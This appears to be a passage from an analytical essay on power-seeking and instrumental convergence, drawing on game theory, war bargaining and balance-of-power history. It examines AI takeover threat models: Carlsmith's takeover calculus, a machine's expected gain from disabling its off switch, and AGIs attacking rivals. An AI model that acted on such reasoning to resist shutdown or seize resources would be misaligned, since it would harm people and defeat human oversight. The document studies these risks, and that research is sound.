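The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent has a pool of resources, which can include anything that makes further actions possible, such as energy, machines or technical knowledge. At each step, it divides the pool among the regions and chooses an action in each region that the resources assigned there allow. The action and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources that return to the pool. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a feasible plan with the highest total score.

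Suppose people live in a region that the agent is indifferent to, meaning that the region gets the same score whatever happens there. Whether the agent will leave these people alone depends on whether the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent can spare, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region, because the agent loses nothing by doing so. If the new resources also let the agent achieve a higher score elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This holds even for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than any change the agent could make to the region's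 score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate these results with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and switching a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care more about some regions than others. Suppose there are two regions, a factory of four 0s and a village of four 1s, and the agent cares only about the factory. If it leaves the village alone, the best it can do is burn two of the factory's bits and use the energy to switch the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the village, it can switch all four of the factory's bits and score 4.

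Suppose the agent also values each 1 in the village at w. Leaving the village alone is worth 2 + 4w and burning it all is worth 4, so the village is safe only if w is more than 1/2. Even then, the village is safe only because its bits were already set the way the agent likes. If the villagers preferred an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s, the agent would switch or burn the 0s until at most one was left.

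In this model, trade is another way to get resources from a region. If the villagers offered three units of energy for their safety, an agent that cared only about the factory would score 3 by trading and 4 by burning the village, so it would burn it. If they offered four units, it would gain nothing by attacking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than force or other means would.

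That conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that the agent maximizes its score. It is useful because it directs attention to how much trade and seizure each bring in, but the model provides little information about either amount. It treats the villagers as part of the environment, and the agent knows in advance what every action will do to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model covers other agents only if the agent has some general way of predicting the outcome of its actions in regions that contain them. The model also doesn't include binding promises, so the agent could accept the villagers' three units and then burn the village.

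### When an attempt to take over pays

Attempts to seize power can fail, and they have drawbacks even when they succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often neglect this. In his account, an agent compares its best plan for getting power with its best alternative. He divides this comparison into five factors, which he illustrates with an employee considering hacking her company's payment system to steal about $10 million.

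Her satisfaction without the theft is how much she likes her present job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants the money, given that she would have to spend it abroad under a false name. Her inhibition is how much she minds lying and stealing. She puts her chance of success at about one half, and her aversion to failure is how much she wants to avoid being caught. In simplified form, the attempt pays if

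p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

where p is the chance of success, A the value of the prize, I the inhibition, F the value of failing and S the value of carrying on as before. If she sets her present life at 0, a rich life in hiding at 3, the unpleasantness of the crime at 1 and prison at −6, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, and she goes back to work. A change in any of the five numbers could alter her decision. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to matter for machines.

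The classic argument about AI takeover needs only two of the five factors because it assumes that takeover is easy. It usually concerns a single superintelligent system with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. If such a system is almost certain to succeed, it need not worry about failure. If it can succeed in many ways, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. It will then attempt a takeover if it expects to be even slightly better off in charge of the world, which is plausible for many goals. Tarsney's theorems are similarly most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. For a weaker system, all five factors matter, and we can conclude very little from the usefulness of power alone.

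Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent system might well have such an advantage if AI capabilities increase very fast. But it would arrive in a world that already contained many slightly weaker systems, some of them working on security or belonging to rival projects. This only partly reassures him, because the other systems might join in a takeover, or each might stop obeying people for its own reasons, and people could lose control in either case.

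A simple calculation in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how much the assumption of certain success matters. A machine with a discount factor of 0.99 earns the same reward at every step until people switch it off, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 times the reward for one step. If the machine disables its off switch, it misses one step's reward but collects all the later ones, which are together worth 99 times the reward for one step. It therefore gains by confronting people if any further loss from doing so is less than about 49 steps' reward.

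Saklakov assumes that the confrontation always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the attempt would need a better than 51% chance of success to be worthwhile, even if it lost the machine nothing else. If people switched the machine off with a probability of only 0.1% per step, cooperating would be worth about 91, and confrontation would be better only if it lost the machine less than about 8. But people who are slower to use the off switch are also slower to stop a machine that is doing harm.

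### An illustrative calculation with several rivals

A takeover may become less attractive as the number of rivals grows, since the agent has more of them to defeat. Suppose, for illustration, that total control is worth 1 to an agent and failure is worth 0. The agent must defeat all k rivals, and it has an independent 0.9 chance against each. The expected value of the attempt is then 0.9^k.

If peace is worth 0.6 regardless of the number of rivals, an agent does better by trying to seize everything against up to four of them, because its chance of success is about 0.66 (0.9⁴) against four and 0.59 (0.9⁵) against five. If peace instead gives the agent only an equal share of the total, worth 1/(k + 1) with k rivals, the attempt is the better choice against up to 33. With ten rivals, the agent has a 35% chance of getting everything, compared with a peaceful share of 9%. With 33, the chance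 is 3.1% and the share is 2.9%. Adding agents therefore deters seizure only if peace remains valuable enough to each of them.

The result also depends on the agent's attitude toward risk and failure. The table shows the largest number of rivals the agent can face and still expect to gain from an attempt.

| Value of peace | Failure is worth 0 | Failure is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, however many rivals there are | 4 | 2 |
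| An equal share, 1/(k + 1) | 33 | 5 |
| The square root of an equal share | 12 | 2 |

The square root represents an agent for whom the first resources matter more than the last, as they do for most people. Such an agent would value a tenth of the world about a third as much as the whole, so it has more to lose by gambling. For an agent that gets an equal share, making failure worse than ending up with nothing has an even larger effect, reducing the limit from 33 rivals to 5.

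The result also depends on the contests being independent. If all the rivals ran the same software and one flaw exposed them all, the agent would have a 0.9 chance of overcoming them together, and extra rivals would offer no protection. They would make attacking more attractive if they also reduced each agent's share under peace. But rivals who saw an attack coming could join forces, making each one harder to defeat.

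### Why rational agents may still fight

So far the value of peace has been fixed, but agents can also bargain over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that if fighting is costly, there should always be a bargain that both sides prefer. In his example, two parties can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B shares c_A and c_B of what is at stake, both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like.

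To explain a war, one must therefore show both that each side had something to gain from it and why they did not avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing on roughly the result they expected.

Fearon's first explanation is private information. If both parties are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war and no division can satisfy them. Rational parties can disagree like this if each knows something about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't. They could tell each other, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them just by announcing that its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

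Parties who agree about their strength may still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose whoever attacks first in the $100 dispute has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55, and no division of $100 can give both parties that much. Each would rather split the money evenly than fight at even odds, but either would break such an agreement unless someone else enforced it. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages seldom make peace impossible on their own. In July 1914, for instance, European leaders believed strongly in these advantages, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons.

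Fearon considered shifts in relative strength more important. Suppose that A and B divide $100 in each of three years, and that a war costs each of them $20 and gives the winner all the money from then on. They are equally strong in the first year, but from the second year A would win 90% of the time. If B fights at once, it can expect half of the $300, less the $20 cost of war, or $130. If B waits, a war in the second year would gain it nothing on average, because a 10% chance of the remaining $200 is worth only the $20 that the war costs. A could therefore keep all the money from then on. Even if A gives B the whole first $100 to keep the peace, B does better by attacking. An even split over the three years would give each of them $150, but A cannot bind itself to keep sharing once it is strong. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the terms it would have to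 accept later, and it may do so even if it does not expect to be attacked.

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are also hard to divide. The parties could draw lots for the prize, but the loser would have no reason to give it up without fighting. Powell (2006) therefore argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies a similar classification to machines. He asks whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would be clever enough to avoid wars that they all regard as wasteful. AGIs might have ways of building trust that people lack, such as letting a rival inspect copies of themselves. But early AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can make themselves transparent, and one that stopped to redesign itself for transparency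 might fall behind its rivals. Complex systems may also take too many resources to check.

Agents that are perfectly honest and can make binding promises could still make incompatible commitments. For example, two agents might each bind themselves to accept no less than 60% of a prize, without knowing that the other was doing the same. Clifton also warns that training can produce agents that favor conflict. If developers select the agents that perform best relative to others, an agent can gain by harming its opponents, even if it also loses something. It then has less reason to avoid conflict and finds fewer peaceful bargains acceptable.

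People may also fight one another over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a serious risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence. The other states would then be in B's position. Handing the decisions to machines would not necessarily help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that people may delegate to AI agents to gain an advantage over competitors, and this could make conflicts start faster and grow larger.

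### What a weaker agent has to offer

Bargains between rivals depend on what each could win by fighting. Stronger agents need some other reason to trade with an agent too weak to fight, and the theory of comparative advantage seems to provide one. According to this theory, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative abilities differ.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 20 designs or carry out 10 repairs, while a person can produce 1 design or carry out 2 repairs. The AI system could produce two designs in the time it takes to do one repair. If it gives the person one design for each repair, it gives up two designs for two repairs, instead of the four it would forgo by doing the repairs itself. The person gets two designs for an hour's work instead of one. Both are better off, although the AI system is 20 times faster at designing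 and 5 times faster at repairs.

Comparative advantage makes trading better than not interacting, but not necessarily better than taking, because the person's resources may be worth more to the AI system than the person's work. In this example, the AI system gains two designs from an hour of trade. If the land and electricity that support the person could instead run another copy of the system for that hour, taking them would yield 20 designs.

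Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this argument against Hall and Waser. They estimate that a square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, about the energy in a person's daily food, and that living matter stores roughly another hundred million joules per square metre. Space contains far more energy, but a sufficiently capable agent could take both. A rebuttal would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They accept that trade may well be the easiest way to get resources from people as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. So their disagreement with Waser is largely about how unequal in power the machine and humanity will be.

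According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), if humans can work with only one of several AIs, competition among the AIs can give humans the whole value of their cooperation. But that value falls to zero as the AIs stop depending on humans, no matter how many AIs there are. If several AIs care about humans to some degree, each also prefers that another AI support them.

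### Using law to change the payoffs

The gains from taking also depend on the rules, which people can change. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, without a change in the rules, permanently disempowering or destroying the other side would be the dominant strategy for both humans and AGIs, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. This would hold even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AIs some of the rights that corporations have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. These rights are meant to protect people, whether or not AIs have interests that matter morally.

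A human promise not to attack would be a weak substitute for contracts. *Beyond Control*, a summary of Salib and Goldstein's argument, reports that peace based on such a promise depends on narrow assumptions and could collapse after a slight change in the balance of power. Contracts let the two sides make many small exchanges over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein argue that these would bring far greater total gains than war. In Carlsmith's terms, an AI that can keep what it earns is more satisfied without a takeover and has more to lose from a failed one.

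This is a good answer to the claim that seizure is always advantageous, but it assumes that people will still have something to sell. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AGIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. It mentioned cost disease, in which services that still need human labour take up more of an economy's spending as manufacturing becomes more productive. People might therefore earn a good living from the few things that machines did not do more cheaply, but only if such things exist. The comparison with manufacturing is also less reassuring because AGIs, unlike factory machines, might have their own uses for the land people live on.

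The law must also be able to restrain the stronger party. If an AI could defeat any police force, the law would not reduce what it gains by seizing property. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that powerful AIs might uphold property rights anyway, because the same rights would protect them from each other. This makes a world with several strong AIs more promising than a world with one. But the AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. In the 1880s, European powers negotiated rules for claiming territory in Africa that limited conflict among those powers but did nothing for the people who lived there. A weaker party has better prospects if the stronger ones need its support against each other.

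## How other agents respond to one that grows powerful

Rivals can choose whom to fight and have reason to choose whoever threatens them most. An agent that grows stronger may therefore win more of its fights but also attract more of them. A puzzle about a three-person duel, which has appeared in puzzle books since the 1930s, shows that a stronger agent can end up worse off because it is attacked more often.

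### The three-person duel

In *Triple Duel*, a university's version of the puzzle, Smith, Brown and Jones stand at the corners of a triangle and fire single shots in turn until only one of them is alive. Smith never misses, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%, and all three know this. They draw lots for the firing order and keep to it. Each may aim anywhere, so he may miss on purpose.

After the first death, the two survivors fight a duel. Smith never misses, so an opponent who fires first against him gets only one shot. Jones survives such a duel with probability 1/2 and Brown with probability 4/5. Jones has some chance x of surviving a duel with Brown in which Jones fires first. His first shot hits with probability 1/2. Both men miss with probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, and the duel then starts over. So x = 1/2 + x/10, which gives x = 5/9. If Brown fires first, Jones survives only if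 Brown misses, which leaves Jones firing first, so his chance is 1/5 × 5/9 = 1/9.

While all three are alive, Smith should shoot at Brown, because whoever he spares gets the next shot at him. He would survive Jones's shot half the time but Brown's only a fifth of the time. Brown should shoot at Smith, who will otherwise kill him. Jones should fire into the air. If Jones killed Brown, Smith would kill him, and if he killed Smith, he would survive the duel with Brown only one time in nine. If he waits until one of the others is dead, he gets the first shot at the survivor, and his chance of surviving is 1/2 against Smith or 5/9 against Brown.

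Half the time Smith's turn comes before Brown's, and he kills Brown. Otherwise Brown fires first, kills Smith four times in five, and dies if he misses. Smith therefore goes on to face Jones with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 3/5, and Brown does so with probability 2/5. Their chances of surviving the whole contest are:

- Smith: 3/5 × 1/2 = 30%
- Brown: 2/5 × 4/9 = 17.8%
- Jones: 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 5/9 = 52.2%

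*Solution to: The Truel*, which works through all six firing orders separately, arrives at the same figures.

Smith would be safer if he were a worse shot. If an eye injury cut his hit rate to 45% and the others knew it, Brown and Jones would shoot at each other while Smith fired into the air, and his chance of survival would rise to 54%. So although accuracy helps in any exchange of fire, he has an instrumental reason to give some of it up. He would do even better by only pretending to be injured. The others aim at him because they know how accurate he is, so if the pretense worked, nobody would aim at him, he would have the first shot at whoever was left, and he would survive every time.

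### When the best shot does best

The table shows how the chances of survival change with the rules and with Jones's aim.

| Rules | Smith | Brown | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Every turn must be a real shot | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| The players draw lots before every shot | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Original rules, but Jones hits only 20% of the time | 48% | 30% | 22% |

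The second row shows the figures from Grinshpan's *A three–way duel* for the same three hit rates. Jones must now shoot at Smith and loses the advantage of waiting, but he still does best. The third row follows from the method in Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*. Here Jones is allowed to miss on purpose, but he chooses to shoot at Smith because he can no longer count on having the first shot at the survivor. Under both sets of rules, the other two aim at Smith, and he comes last. Archetti (2011) used contests of this kind to help explain why weaker types persist in animal populations when one might expect stronger ones to replace them.

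The result is reversed in the last row. Nobody shoots at Jones until the end, but he hits so rarely that this helps him little. Under the original rules, Smith has the best chance once Jones's hit rate falls below about 36%.

A sudden increase in Smith's power also helps him survive. Suppose he has a second pistol and can kill both opponents in one turn. Both now want him killed before that turn, but each would rather the other did it. If the firing order is Jones, Brown, Smith, then Jones does best to fire into the air and leave Brown to shoot at Smith. This raises Jones's chance of survival from 28% to 44%, although it also doubles Smith's from 10% to 20%. Over all six orders, Smith survives at least half the time.

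Smith and Brown might also agree to kill Jones first, but Smith would break the agreement on his first turn. If he kept it, Brown would shoot next and Smith would survive one time in five, compared with one time in two if he shot Brown. A subtler kind of collusion can last. In *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, everyone gets nothing if all three players decline to shoot one after another. If both stronger players have their turns before the weakest, they can hold their fire in equilibrium and force him to shoot at one of them. He chooses his target at random, and the strongest player gains whenever the weakest hits the middle one. In this equilibrium, the strongest has the best chance of survival. The game also has the usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other, and the rules don't determine which one they will play.

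Ferguson asked what hit rates three players would choose if they picked one after another before a duel. If they draw lots before every shot to decide who fires, the first picks 50%, the second 100% and the third just under 50%, and their chances of winning are about 25%, 33% and 42%. If they fire in a fixed order from the worst shot to the best, and may miss on purpose, they pick about 20%, 47% and 100%. The player with the 100% hit rate then does best, with a 42% chance of winning, even though he fires last. These results support the claim that power can be a disadvantage, but not that it usually is.

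All these versions also assume that only one player can win. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) describes work by the game theorists Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams on players who want to live and do not mind if others do too. If three players who never miss have one bullet each and fire in a fixed order, the first should fire into the air. He is then no threat, so the second shoots the third and two people survive. With unlimited bullets, there may be no shooting, because nobody wants to fire first. Kilgour and Brams found that small details of the rules could change the best strategy, but that, fairly consistently, the best marksman was in a weak position and pacts were fragile.

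### Balancing among states

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether weaker states balance against one that grows powerful, that is, whether they act together or separately to check it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states without a government above them care first about security. They balance by building up their own forces or forming alliances, and if they are free to choose, they join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. A state that seeks dominance should therefore expect resistance, and Waltz thought that sensible states would want only enough power to be safe.

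He contrasted this with a contest for the leadership of a political party, where the other candidates tend to join whoever pulls ahead, since they can still hope for a post and losing does not endanger them. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read (2011) discusses Mark Haugaard's similar point that the losers of an election accept the result because the rules leave them able to compete again. Whether others resist a growing power thus depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if it wins.

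John Mearsheimer starts from much the same picture of states as Waltz but expects them to behave more aggressively. He holds that each state's overriding aim is to "maximize its share of world power", as Read quotes him. No state can be sure of another's intentions or know how much power it will need later, so the safest position is to be far stronger than everyone else. He also thinks that balancing is often slow and inefficient because threatened states try to leave the fighting to one another. He thus disagrees with Waltz largely about how reliably other states resist.

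Even a state that wants only to be safe can provoke resistance. If it buys tanks to guard its border, its neighbour cannot be sure that they will stay there and may buy tanks too. Both have then spent money without becoming safer. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when the same weapons serve both purposes. A fortress, which cannot move, alarms a neighbour less than a tank does.

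Because of the security dilemma, balancing may not discourage power-seeking. Balancers have to acquire power themselves, so many agents may still arm as fast as they can even when none can dominate. Balancing is more likely to limit how much power one agent ends up with than how hard agents try to get it.

The theory also applies best to power that can win wars. Read points out that if power means the ability to win a future war, one state's gain is necessarily another's loss. David Baldwin objected that superior forces can be very effective in one situation and worse than useless in another, and Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that military force is often irrelevant to disputes over trade or money. A state that grows rich by selling its neighbours better machines may alarm them less than one that grows rich by taking their ports, although wealth can later pay for an army.

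### Does balancing work?

Much of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from elsewhere, spanning more than 2,000 years. They included Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The study found no general tendency towards balance. In the companion book, the editors concluded that balanced and lopsided distributions of power had been about equally common.

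One of the clearest failures to contain a growing power occurred in China before 221 BC. The state of Qin faced six major rivals that had good reason to combine against it. They formed alliances, but these kept breaking up, and Qin used bribes, threats and separate deals to divide its rivals before conquering them one after another. Each rival preferred to leave the fighting to the others. A state that could not count on its allies also had reason to come to terms with Qin, which weakened those still resisting.

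Wohlforth and his colleagues also mention that states were unsure where the main threat lay and had difficulty copying a rival's successful reforms. Where no single power took over, it was often because conquerors could not administer what they had won or because new states entered from outside. This weakens the historical case for Waltz's mechanism, since some balances of power lasted for reasons that had little to do with balancing. We cannot estimate from eight cases chosen for comparison how often a would-be conqueror will fail, and we can learn little from them about rulers who decided against conquest because they expected resistance. But the cases do show that a coalition will not reliably form in time.

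Small groups of people seem to have been better at keeping any one member from becoming dominant. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports of nomadic foraging bands that did this. They gossiped about a man who gave orders, then mocked or ignored him. If that failed, they might leave him behind, drive him out or, in extreme cases, kill him. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, people belittled a successful hunter's kill so that he would not begin to think of himself as a chief. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force.

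Boehm's evidence comes from ethnographers' reports, which may miss quieter forms of dominance, and not all foragers lived this way. On the northwest coast of North America, people who fished and stored large amounts of food had hereditary nobles and slaves. The comparison with states is still useful. Members of a small band see each other every day and notice arrogance early. Ridiculing someone takes little effort, so they have less reason to leave it to others. Even the strongest man is vulnerable while he sleeps, and Boehm also stressed that hunting weapons let a weak man kill a strong one.

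These cases suggest when balancing will deter an agent from seeking more power. The others must notice its gain in power while they can still respond, and together they must be able to defeat it or inflict losses that outweigh what it would gain by winning. Each must stand to lose enough from delay that it won't leave the work to the others or accept an offer to change sides. The agent must also expect to be better off if it holds back. If the others will attack it whatever it does, it has a reason to become as strong as it can.

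### Teammates that limit one another's power

People can also train artificial agents to avoid depending on one another. In the method Li and Dennis propose, one agent's power over another is how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for a single step. Each agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ sets how much this vulnerability matters.

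In one of Li and Dennis's small games, a player can choose a risky action worth 3 that lets the other player reduce its payoff to 0, or a safe action worth 2. The player scores the risky action at 3 − 3λ and the safe one at 2, so it plays safe when λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis proved that every finite game has an equilibrium for agents that score actions this way, by relating the game to one in which, with probability λ, an enemy takes control of a teammate for one randomly chosen step. An agent trained this way behaves as if the probability of betrayal were about λ.

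Their main tests used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook handles onions and the other tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle, and each has a private pot farther away. The pair can make nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot, but only eight if both use their private pots. The cook who uses the shared pot is vulnerable, because the other can spoil the soup with one wrong ingredient. In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and a wrong mixture causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000.

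Li and Dennis compared ordinary training with two methods of limiting power. One occasionally made a teammate act as a saboteur during training. The other penalized vulnerability at every step. The power figures below are totals over a run.

| Kitchen and training method | Task reward | Power over one cook | Power over the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, occasional sabotage | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
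| Ordinary, penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive, occasional sabotage | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive, penalty at every step | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The penalty reduced the task reward by about a tenth in both kitchens. It reduced each cook's exposure by about 60% in the ordinary kitchen and removed nearly all of it in the explosive one. Training with occasional sabotage protected the cooks in the ordinary kitchen, where λ was 0.25, but not reliably in the explosive one. There λ was 0.0001, and sabotage was so rare that the cooks had few chances to learn from it.

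Li and Dennis applied the penalty in every state. If it had applied only at the start of a run, the agents would have stopped guarding against a teammate as soon as it betrayed them, because the model allows for only one betrayal.

These cooks do not attack or weaken a powerful teammate. They give up some output to use pots that it cannot reach, which avoids the security dilemma because it threatens nobody. But the experiments involved only cooks with the same goal, and the measure covers one hostile step at a time, so it could miss an agent that gathers power through a long series of steps, each harmless on its own. The penalty method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and show what a different action would have done, and people rarely have one outside a game.

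### Several advanced AI systems

In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether power-seeking AGIs would end up with one in control or several. Their simplest model has two AGIs. The leader begins to develop first, and its rival follows after a lag L. The leader needs time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the rival, and the rival needs time D to prepare a defence that would stop it. The leader wins if

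A < L + D

For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the rival is ready after 18 days and survives. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes only 6, the leader strikes long before its rival can respond, so balancing fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give provisional reasons to expect such cases. When investments are small, cyberattacks seem easier than defence, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not found. Unpredictable jumps in ability could also make the lag long, but having more projects would tend to shorten it.

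The AGIs then decide whether to attack by weighing the outcomes, much as in Carlsmith's account of takeover. If an AGI would be no worse off after a failed attack than if it had held back, any chance of success is reason enough to attack. Other AGIs could make failure worse than holding back by refusing to trade with a failed attacker or by retaliating. When there are more AGIs, an attacker also has to divide its resources among more targets, and each AGI has more potential attackers to guard against.

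An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, since a more advanced rival could destroy it while it was still preparing to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AGIs less certain about their rank. Fearon argues that private information about strength is a cause of war, but his parties are trying to agree on a bargain, while the AGIs in this model cannot bargain. If real AGIs could bargain, the same uncertainty might prevent a deal that would have kept the peace.

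The model leaves out two of the main difficulties with balancing. In the model, each AGI defends itself, and a completed defence works against every attacker, so no AGI has to rely on allies that might hold back or change sides. A defence also cannot be used as a weapon, so preparing one alarms nobody. But real security software that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, so an AGI searching its own systems for weaknesses might look to its rivals much like one preparing to break into theirs.

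Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with several AGIs. If each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner will probably not share them, whereas a large population would include some that did. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states sometimes do. But people could also become casualties of a long conflict among the AGIs, and encouraging more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build AGI. The model also treats the contest as a single encounter, so an AGI cannot gain or lose a reputation for restraint.

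## What repeated dealings and selection reward

An agent that expects to meet the same neighbours again has to consider how they will treat it next time. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose the organ restorer and her neighbour each decide every week whether to do their share of looking after the van. If both do, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5.

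In a single week, she gets more by defecting whatever he does. If he cooperates, she gets 5 points instead of 3, and if he defects, she gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for him, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would bring them an average of 2.5 each, which is still less than 3.

### How repetition makes cooperation worthwhile

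Now suppose that after each week there is a probability w that they will share the van for another. He plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first week and then copying whatever she did the week before. If she always cooperates, she can expect 3/(1 − w) points. If she always defects, she gets 5 points in the first week and 1 in each later week, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Always cooperating is at least as good as this if w is at least 1/2. If she alternates, starting with defection, she gets 5 and 0 in alternate weeks, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). This is no better than always cooperating if w is at least 2/3. No other plan does better than the best of these three, so when w is at least 2/3, both playing tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium, even if neither is kind or trusts the other.

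In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod explains why the number of rounds must be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, because their choices can't affect any later round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one player always defects, the other's best response is to defect too, so permanent defection is an equilibrium at every value of w. In a short essay that shares the book's title, Axelrod argues that cooperation can still spread from a small cluster of people who reciprocate. With w = 0.9, two players of tit for tat each earn 30 points over the whole relationship, and two defectors each earn 10. A player of tit for tat who meets a defector earns 9. In a large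 population of defectors, a few newcomers who play tit for tat do better than the defectors if more than 1/21 of the newcomers' dealings, about 5%, are with each other.

Axelrod's best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War. In quiet sectors, soldiers did not shell the enemy's ration wagons because the enemy could shell theirs in return. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and they kept up this restraint against their commanders' orders.

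### The tournaments

To find out which strategies do well, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament. He received 14 entries, added a program that chose at random, and had each program play every other. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry, and it won. Axelrod then published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

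Axelrod attributed a program's success to four properties. A successful program avoided unnecessary conflict by cooperating as long as the other player did. It was provocable, responding quickly to an uncalled-for defection, and forgiving afterward. Its behavior was also clear enough for the other player to recognize the pattern and adapt, which matters because players have little reason to cooperate if they can't tell that cooperation will be returned.

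Tit for tat cannot finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it never defects until the other player has done so. It won overall by collecting good scores from many draws and narrow defeats. Programs that beat their opponents often did so in matches where both scored badly. A strategy can therefore look weak if we judge its power by comparing the two players in a match, but strong if we compare total scores at the end.

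Forty-five years later, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs, 63 by their count, to run again. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times to average out the random choices that some programs make. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time and a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. The program that originally came second dropped to twelfth, possibly because of a programming error. Even so, the fifteen programs that did best in 1980 cooperated in 80% to 95% of their moves.

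When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original field had been unusually favourable to tit for tat. According to *A new preprint* (2025), a summary of the work, the best program from Axelrod's second tournament came sixteenth in their largest tournament. Almost all of the programs above it were sophisticated strategies that researchers had produced with reinforcement learning. This weakens the case for simplicity more than the case for cooperation. It doesn't settle whether a strategy should be clear, since opponents can still find a complicated program's behaviour easy to understand.

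Tit for tat also does poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and a second mistake can leave them both defecting. With rare errors on both sides, they spend equal time in all four outcomes in the long run and average only 2.25. Borufsen's program had special rules for escaping both alternating retaliation and mutual defection.

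### Extortion

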